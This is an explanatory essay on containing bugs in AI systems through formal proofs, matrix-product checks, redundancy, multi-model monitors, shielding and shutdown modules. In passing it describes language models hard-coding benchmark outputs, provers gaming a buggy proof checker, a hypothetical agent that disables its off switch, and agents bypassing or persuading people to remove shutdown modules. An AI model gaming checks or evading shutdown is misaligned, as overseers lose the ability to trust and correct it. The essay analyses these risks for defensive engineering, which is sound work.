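This equation is true only at x = 0, so nobody can finish the proof. Its right-hand side shows what the program should compute, and after the programmer corrects the code, the proof succeeds. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so people can rely on a finished proof without understanding it or trusting whoever wrote it.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training models whose calculations include random steps. Let b be the gradient that Certigrad computes in one run, θ a parameter of the model, and C the cost that training should reduce. Their main theorem is

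E[b] = ∇θ E[C],

where E is the average over the random steps. One run may give a gradient that is too high or too low, but the errors cancel out on average. Testers struggle to find bugs in such code because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make training go badly. While working on the proof, Selsam and colleagues found two mistakes in a short piece of their own code.

The proof doesn't slow training down, because the computer checks it only once, during development. When training a small image model, Certigrad took 7 percent longer per pass through the data than TensorFlow, Google's unverified software, and the model learned equally well. The larger drawback was that the method substantially increased the programmers' workload.

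The theorem depends on several assumptions. Selsam and colleagues took the basic rules of calculus as axioms, and a single false axiom can make any statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 even when x is 0, then

0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Certigrad's proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and Certigrad leaves matrix calculations to a library that its developers did not verify. Rounding and low-level code caused the compiler problems that Anthropic had in 2025.

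Training can go wrong even if all the assumptions hold. If the correct gradient is 1, code that returns 1,001 half the time and −999 the other half satisfies the theorem, but such noisy gradients are nearly useless. Certigrad also uses whatever objective the programmer supplies. If the reward had the wrong sign, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-2 run, Certigrad would correctly compute the gradient of the wrong objective.

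### What testers found in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's behaviour. Regehr and other researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results.

Over three years, the Csmith team reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. The verified compiler CompCert also produced wrong code, but only because of mistakes outside its proof. Six bugs were in an unverified part that reads the source program, and two came from a description of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. Every other compiler the team tested had bugs in the stage that optimises programs. CompCert's proof covers that stage, and the team found no bugs there after about six years of processor time.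 Regehr adds that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They reviewed and tested the systems for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

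| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A server that carried out a repeated request twice would still pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

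Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row could make servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated one of the specification bugs by changing seven lines of a system called IronFleet so that it no longer discarded repeated requests. The altered version still passed verification, even though a bank using it might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover discarding repeated requests, and that their definition of correctness did not require it. Engineers can find gaps in other specifications by breaking the code on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the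 specification has left something out.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three prototypes and may have missed some bugs. But they also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols, so the proofs do seem to have prevented the kind of bug they targeted.

### What people still have to trust

After a proof, people no longer have to trust the verified code, but they still have to trust the specification, the proof checker, the connections to unverified software, and the hardware, where silent data corruption can spoil a correct program's results. These make up the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the claim to hold. The chance of a serious fault is at most the sum of the chances for each part:

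p ≤ p(code) + p(specification) + p(checker) + p(connections) + p(hardware).

Suppose these are 20, 5, 0.1, 4 and 1 percent, for a limit of 30.1 percent. Proving the code correct removes the first term and lowers the limit to 10.1 percent. Further work on the code can't lower it any more, so engineers should turn to the specification and the connections.

### Which earlier bugs could a proof have caught?

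Several of the faults in real AI systems broke a rule that programmers could have stated exactly.

| Fault | Theorem that would have exposed it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reorganisation of OpenAI's code reversed GPT-2's reward | For every input, the new code gives the same result as the old | The old code may be wrong too |
| Graders at Anthropic and OpenAI read models' reasoning | The grader receives the same text whatever the reasoning contains | The specification may treat some of the reasoning as part of the answer |
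| Anthropic's servers dropped the most probable token | The compiled program always keeps the most probable token | A proof about the source code alone would miss a compiler bug |
| Anthropic's hacking tests had an open network | No machine in the test can reach the internet | The engineers' description of the network may be wrong |

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, recommends the approach in the first row more generally. Programmers write a slow program that is obviously correct, then prove that a fast one gives the same results. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in its success, but this method avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification.

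The theorem about graders is stronger than the alteration test, which covers only the episodes and changes that testers try. Proving it also doesn't require verifying the language model that does the grading, because the theorem concerns only the code that assembles the grader's input.

### Why correct training code is not enough

Even a perfect proof of the training code would not show that the trained model behaves well, since correct code can still produce a misaligned model, as in emergent misalignment. To rule out such an outcome, engineers would have to verify the finished model, by proving that

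for every allowed input x, the output f(x) satisfies ψ.

Engineers can write a formal specification for some narrow requirements, such as keeping a steering angle within limits. But nobody has one for "beneficial", as Russell and colleagues pointed out.

Verifying a model's weights is a separate problem. Programmers usually have a reason for each line they write, and they can build a proof from those reasons, but training produces billions of numbers without any such explanation. Although the model's arithmetic is exactly defined, there is no obvious way to use it to prove that the model will never give a harmful answer in any conversation.

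### Checking an agent that a fault has altered

An automatic check cannot reliably tell which alterations make an agent dangerous. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the paper's conditions for corrigibility. A program that could do this could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

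For any program M, one can write an agent that behaves perfectly while running M in the background but disables its off switch if M ever stops. This agent is dangerous if and only if M stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if they design it with a proof in mind. The problem also becomes decidable if the checker considers only the first H steps, since a finite agent and environment have a finite number of possible histories over that time. However, this check would pass an agent that first misbehaves after step H.

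The paper also claims that a randomised check of a limited number of steps can be fast. This seems too strong, because the paper defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of a violation. An agent might misbehave only after drawing one particular 100-bit random number, and a checker that ran it a billion times would almost certainly never see this happen. A fast check can more plausibly show that the chance of a violation is below some chosen level. For unlimited periods, the paper suggests restricting the kinds of agent people build, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of detection and response.

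### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its code. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

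Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model predicts how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar. The specification allows at most a one in a million chance per day of a dangerously low level. The verifier proves that the controller stays within this limit for every patient and situation in the model. If the model ignores alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof does not cover a patient who has been drinking.

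Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

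The proposal could apply directly to bugs, because the guarantee is meant to cover hardware and software as well as the AI agent. Engineers could add a class of faults F, such as the failure of any single sensor, to the world model and prove that the pump stays safe under every fault in F, but they would have to think of those faults first.

The proposal is hardest to defend for general-purpose assistants. An email's effects depend on what its reader decides to do, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of that. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to overestimate possible effects when it can't predict them exactly. But if the model allows for every possible reaction to an email, almost no email could be verified as safe. They also acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. This helps if their flaws differ,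 but not if they all leave out the same kind of harm.

A supporter of verification can reply that tests also depend on assumptions, including that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. The assumptions in a formal model are at least written down, so other people can criticise them. This is a good argument for trying verification on insulin pumps, where doctors can say fairly precisely what counts as dangerous, but it doesn't make a model of human society easier to build.

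The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop these ideas. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity because AI has advanced rapidly. The current plan includes tools for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified work. Software is an easier place to start, because a specification for a program is usually much simpler than a definition of harm.

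### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI models can now write some of them. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for any data x smaller than a gigabyte. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the user can set the size limit.

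This theorem is useful, but it covers only part of what people want from zlib. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that no correct compressor would produce.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified zlib by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report two bugs after 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. One left the program open to a denial-of-service attack, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. Just as with CompCert, testers found bugs around the proof but not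 in the code it covered.

AI can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that studies existing software, decides what to prove and writes the proofs with almost no human work. The system produced over 1,200 theorems about three software projects and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems matters less than what they cover. One check that Fonseca and colleagues examined could never fail, because it tested a condition that the program had just established. An AI system could write many theorems like that without making anyone safer. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or an AI safety monitor, and argues that public specifications would at least let people inspect that choice.

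As AI-written proofs get longer, people depend more on the program that checks them. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic has announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits also found a bug, present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof a few lines long appear checked.

In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the false result to a bug in the kernel.

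These bugs don't show that Anthropic's proof or any other is wrong, and an honest programmer would probably never trigger one by accident. The risk is greater if developers train a model by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, because training would then reinforce an exploit as readily as a genuine proof. The false disproof shows that a proof checker can be gamed, although de Moura wrote in February that "A proof cannot be gamed". A bug in Lean could also affect many projects at once. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), which recommends formal methods for overseeing AI, says there is no comparable alternative to Lean.

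### Does AI-written code have more bugs?

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged the previous month. That figure doesn't show whether the code has more or fewer bugs than code written by people. De Moura states that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests, and that newer, larger models do not write much safer code than older ones. His claims don't show this either, because he gives no failure rate for human programmers on the same tasks, and a company's reviewers may catch many faults before merging.

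Even if AI models make fewer mistakes per line, more bugs may reach users. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines with one bug per 1,000 lines, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the 100 bugs, leaving 20. With AI, the team writes 500,000 lines with half as many bugs per line, or 250 bugs. If the reviewers still have time to read only 100,000 lines, chosen at random, they see 50 of these bugs and catch 40, so 210 remain. Machine-checked proofs could help because checking them takes little human time, although people would still have to review the specifications.

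Bug reports are a poor guide to whether code is getting worse, because AI is also getting better at finding bugs. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. Many of those flaws may be years old. A fairer comparison would be to search AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty with the same tools and count the bugs that reviewers missed in each.

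## Can checks, redundancy and simple fallbacks contain the remaining bugs?

Checks, redundancy and simple fallbacks can contain a remaining bug if engineers can say exactly what must not happen, such as a wrong matrix product or a robot driving down the stairs. They help much less when the harm depends on what an answer means or what people do with it. Unlike a proof about code, they don't require anyone to understand the faulty part, but another part must work, such as a checking program, a vote counter or a brake.

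### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that detects a wrong product with far less work. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, gives the steps for two matrices A and B and a claimed product C:

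1. Choose a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ, and otherwise accept it.

Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications. A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a defective chip returns 51 instead of 50. The column r has four possible values.

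| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

At least half of the possible columns r of zeros and ones expose any given wrong product C. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry d in row i and column j of D isn't zero. Entry i of Dr is a sum that includes d·r_j. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so the sum can be zero for only one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2. With a fresh random column each time, it passes k trials with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, as a course at UIUC (2019) notes, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty trials.

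The bound holds whether a chip, a programmer or an attacker caused the error, as long as nobody could see r before settling on C.

Based on the number of multiplications, ten trials of the test on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns should add 0.7 percent to the work. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, measured an overhead of 8.1 percent on an Nvidia H100, because GPUs are less efficient at multiplying a large matrix by a thin one. The overhead was only 0.48 percent at a width of 32,768, but it was 185 percent at a width of 1,024, where repeating the multiplication would have been faster.

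Rounding weakens the guarantee because it makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when nothing has gone wrong. The test therefore has to ignore differences within a tolerance. In Veit's experiments, it never detected an error half as large as the tolerance and always detected one 1.5 times as large. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to errors that clearly exceed the tolerance.

Freivalds's test can also expose software bugs that ordinary tests miss. Veit describes how language models wrote GPU programs that seemed to run 50 to 120 times faster than the originals but exploited loopholes in the benchmark, for example by hard-coding outputs for particular inputs. A matrix program that exploits such loopholes can pass a fixed set of examples, but it would probably fail Freivalds's test the first time it returned a wrong product in use.

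### Checksums on AI chips

Engineers often protect AI chips with a simpler, related test called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984. It replaces the random column with a column of ones, so Cr becomes a list of C's row sums, or checksums. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) calls ABFT the state of the art for protecting the matrix multiplications in a language model's linear layers, and notes that it adds much less overhead than running everything twice.

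A second set of sums can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes weighting each entry by its position in the row. In the example above, the second row should add up to 93, but the chip's version adds up to 94, a difference of 1. With weights of 1 and 2, the sum should be 143 but is 145, a difference of 2. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the error's position, 2, so a program can correct the row by subtracting 1 from its second entry. This works only if the row contains a single error. Errors of +1 and −1 in the same row leave the plain sum unchanged, though a random column would expose them half of the time.

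ABFT needs a tolerance too, and the usual formula for it fails at the precision many AI developers use. The formula assumes that K·u is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, puts K·u at about 32 for the bfloat16 format when K is 4,096. Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 correct multiplications and extrapolated a tolerance that should raise a false alarm once in a million. In tests with simulated faults, the check caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent (76 percent), short of the 90 percent target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 faults in the lowest fraction bits.

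Khosla also found a bug in the code that analysed these checks. It failed to count a fault as detected when the difference between the two sums was not a finite number, even though such a result is a very clear sign of a fault.

Checksums did worse on defective hardware. Ma and colleagues added them to training on their 15 defective machines. They used a 32-bit format because the checksums had raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one machine. Ma and colleagues suggest that most errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, or arose outside the matrix multiplications. The checking may also have reduced the number of errors by lowering the load on the chips.

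Huang and colleagues report a better result when measuring accuracy. In their simulations, checksums on about 31 percent of the matrix work prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss that faults would otherwise have caused. This is compatible with Khosla's result because the bit flips that checksums are most likely to miss barely change a number, so they rarely change an answer. Small errors matter more in training, where they can accumulate in the weights.

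Engineers can also test the chips, but *SDCs in the Wild* reports that standard test programs missed over 60 percent of defective devices. The researchers studied 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster and found that the errors often depended on the exact data, so their diagnostic system repeats the actual training work with the same inputs.

### Why there is no such test for a beneficial answer

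Result checking could also help customers who rely on another company to run a model. However, *Maverick* (2026) notes that Freivalds's test saves little computation when a matrix multiplies a single column, which is the usual calculation when a model writes one token for one user. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the auditor also needs the model's weights, or a proof about them, and companies often keep the weights secret.

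*VRMaaS* (2026) applies a related method to reward models that another company runs. It turns each matrix multiplication into an equation and checks both sides at a random point. This can show that the arithmetic is right, but not that the reward model gives high scores to good answers. The check would probably not have caught the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 run, because the reward model's own multiplications could all have been correct.

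Freivalds's test works because the product AB has a definite right answer and each random trial has at least a one-half chance of exposing an error. The claim that an answer is beneficial has neither property. A medical answer may contain one wrong dose among forty correct sentences, and checking sentences at random could find it only if the checker already knows the right dose. Whether an answer does good also depends on who reads it, since instructions for opening a lock help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar.

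Developers can still check parts of an answer with a program that runs tests on code, verifies a formal proof or rejects any dose above a limit. If people do the checking, extra rounds may not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a review in which a fixed amount of effort goes into checking a language model's matrix product. In this example, five rounds met the paper's standards. The risk of accepting a wrong product was too high with four rounds, and the risk of rejecting a correct one was too high with six or more.

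### Majority voting

When no cheap check exists, engineers can run several copies of a component and accept the result that most of them return. Suppose each of three copies fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 percent. Now suppose a tenth of each copy's faults are common-cause faults, which affect every copy at once. They make the vote fail 0.1 percent of the time by themselves, and the independent faults add about 0.02 percentage points. The vote now fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as before.

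| Share of faults that are common-cause | Three copies fail | Five copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Adding two copies to the vote makes it about 30 times as reliable if all faults are independent, but it hardly helps once a tenth of the faults are common-cause, meaning that they affect all the copies at once. If the copies run the same program, every bug in it is a common-cause fault. Krum can't detect a sign error on all its workers for the same reason.

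### Do independently written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides between the results. The method assumes that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had programmers at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, then ran a million tests on them. Individually, the versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected.

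Suppose each version fails independently once in 10,000 tests. Any given pair would fail together once in 100 million tests. Since 27 versions form 351 pairs, a million tests would produce only three or four joint failures.

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

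E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If versions failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is positive unless every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 percent of inputs each cause 1 percent of versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A version then fails once in 10,000 tests on average, but two versions fail together once in a million tests, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

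Knight and Leveson, as quoted by Ganssle, rejected the assumption that the program versions fail independently. They did so at the 99 percent confidence level, but only for the problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

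Knight and Leveson's experiment counts against the claim that separately written versions fail independently. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that they share fewer faults than identical copies do, and some researchers have used its data to argue that several versions are worth the cost. Knight and Leveson recommended using the method with care and allowing for dependent errors when estimating its reliability.

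Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant versions of a program fail independently when a system must be extremely reliable. To be 95 percent confident that joint failures happen less than once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion runs with no joint failure, which would take 95 years at one run per second.

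Cost used to be another objection, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes every version, the mistakes it tends to make may appear in all of them.

### Can several AI models check one another?

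A second AI model can catch many of the first one's mistakes, but the two may have similar weaknesses. Models from one company may have been trained with the same faulty code. The error that exposed reasoning to Anthropic's reward code affected four Claude models, and if they learned to leave something out of their reasoning as a result, it may have been the same thing in all four. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because the companies train on overlapping internet text, use some of the same published methods and software, and buy chips from the same manufacturers.

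Knight and Leveson's experiment tested conventional programs, so it doesn't show how strongly the failures of AI models are related. Developers could measure this with the same approach, by counting how often two models fail on the same case. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of known harmful actions. If they failed independently, only 1 percent of the actions would get past both. If 6 percent get past both, adding the second monitor removes 40 percent of the first one's misses instead of 90 percent. This measurement covers only the kinds of harm that testers thought to include.

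A vote also requires answers that a program can compare. Two models may give the same advice in different words, or agree on everything except one important detail. Deciding whether their answers match may then require a third model, which can have the same weaknesses as the first two.

A check is less likely to fail at the same time as the system it monitors if the two work differently. If a model tries to contact an outside server, a second model trained on similar data may overlook the attempt because it has the same flaw. A firewall that blocks all outside connections would not share that flaw, because it is not trained.

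### Simplex and shielding

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for control systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, reliable one can take over. A small decision program monitors the machine and switches controllers before the machine reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. The machine then stays safe despite almost any bug in the complex controller, as long as that controller can't interfere with the other two parts.

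Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a complex route planner and a simple controller that can only brake. If the robot moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 17.5 centimetres. The decision program switches to the brake when the stairs are that close, whatever the planner wants to do.

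Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. A shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. To build it, engineers need a model of the agent's surroundings and an exact safety rule. A program starts with the set of all states that obey the rule, removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one safe action.

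For example, suppose a robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and each move of one tile uses one unit of charge. The program first removes states where the robot is away from the charger with no charge. It then removes states where the robot has one unit left and is two or more tiles away, and so on. The robot is safe as long as it has enough charge to return to the charger. The shield therefore lets it move one tile further away only if its charge exceeds its current distance by at least two.

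A shield can protect an agent during and after training. But an agent that never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them, so if a bug later disables the shield, the agent could be more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

Huang and colleagues tested a simple fallback for language models, though it has no separate safe controller. The model generates the first token of its answer twice, and a program compares the two copies. If they differ, the program discards the attempt and starts again. This caught 82.2 percent of the simulated hardware faults that would have reduced accuracy, and increased the time to the first token by 3.37 percent. Most of the missed faults had damaged the stored results of reading the prompt. Both copies use those results, so these were common-cause faults. The method also can't catch a software bug that produces the same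 wrong token both times.

### If the small module fails

Carey accepts that no shutdown button can work if everything is broken, but wants the button's trusted base to be as small as possible. His verified shutdown module must be able to override the rest of the system. Even if the system's reward function, prior or list of possible actions is wrong, it must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe how to build one.

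The robot's brake shows what a small module can and can't do.

| What goes wrong | Does the brake prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| A sign error makes the planner head for the stairs | Yes |
| The floor is wet, so the robot slows down only a quarter as fast | No, because it now needs 55 centimetres to stop |
| The distance sensor reports that the stairs are further away than they are | No |
| After an update, the planner sends commands straight to the motors | No |
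| The robot sucks up an earring | No, because the module considers only the stairs |

Proving the braking code correct would not prevent any of the last four failures. The wet floor breaks an assumption of the proof, and the sensor gives correct code a wrong reading. A sensor that the planner also uses is especially dangerous, because one fault can both send the robot towards the stairs and prevent it from braking.

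A module that rarely acts can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a shutdown module breaks about once in 1,000 days, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests and prompt repairs, it is broken about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 0.35 percent for weekly tests. In Anthropic's hacking tests, two simple safeguards, the sealed network and the command for abandoning a task, failed because of configuration errors. Testing them before each run could have revealed these errors.

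Regular tests don't stop an agent from bypassing the module, as Carey's faulty agent bypasses a working button. Engineers can make bypassing harder by placing the module where every command passes through it, such as between the planner and the motors, and by denying the agent permission to change it. They then also have to trust the wiring and the permission system. A capable agent may also persuade a person to switch the module off.

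The hardest problem is recognising harm. A braking module needs only a distance and a speed, but a module that blocks harmful advice has to interpret language. Today that usually requires another large model, which nobody can verify and which may share the first model's faults. Carey's module avoids this problem by recognising only a shutdown command, but people then have to notice the harm and give the command. Nobody did so in time during OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 run.

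If stopping a system would cause harm, as with a hospital's dispatch system, the fallback has to keep the service running, perhaps with a simple fixed rule or human staff. The fallback also needs to be practiced regularly.

A module that can't judge what an action means can still limit what the system can do. An email assistant could pass every message through a small program that allows at most 20 an hour, and only to addresses the user has approved. Engineers could verify that program without understanding the model. The limits would stop a bug from sending 10,000 messages to strangers, but the assistant could still send an approved colleague a convincing message with a wrong figure in it.
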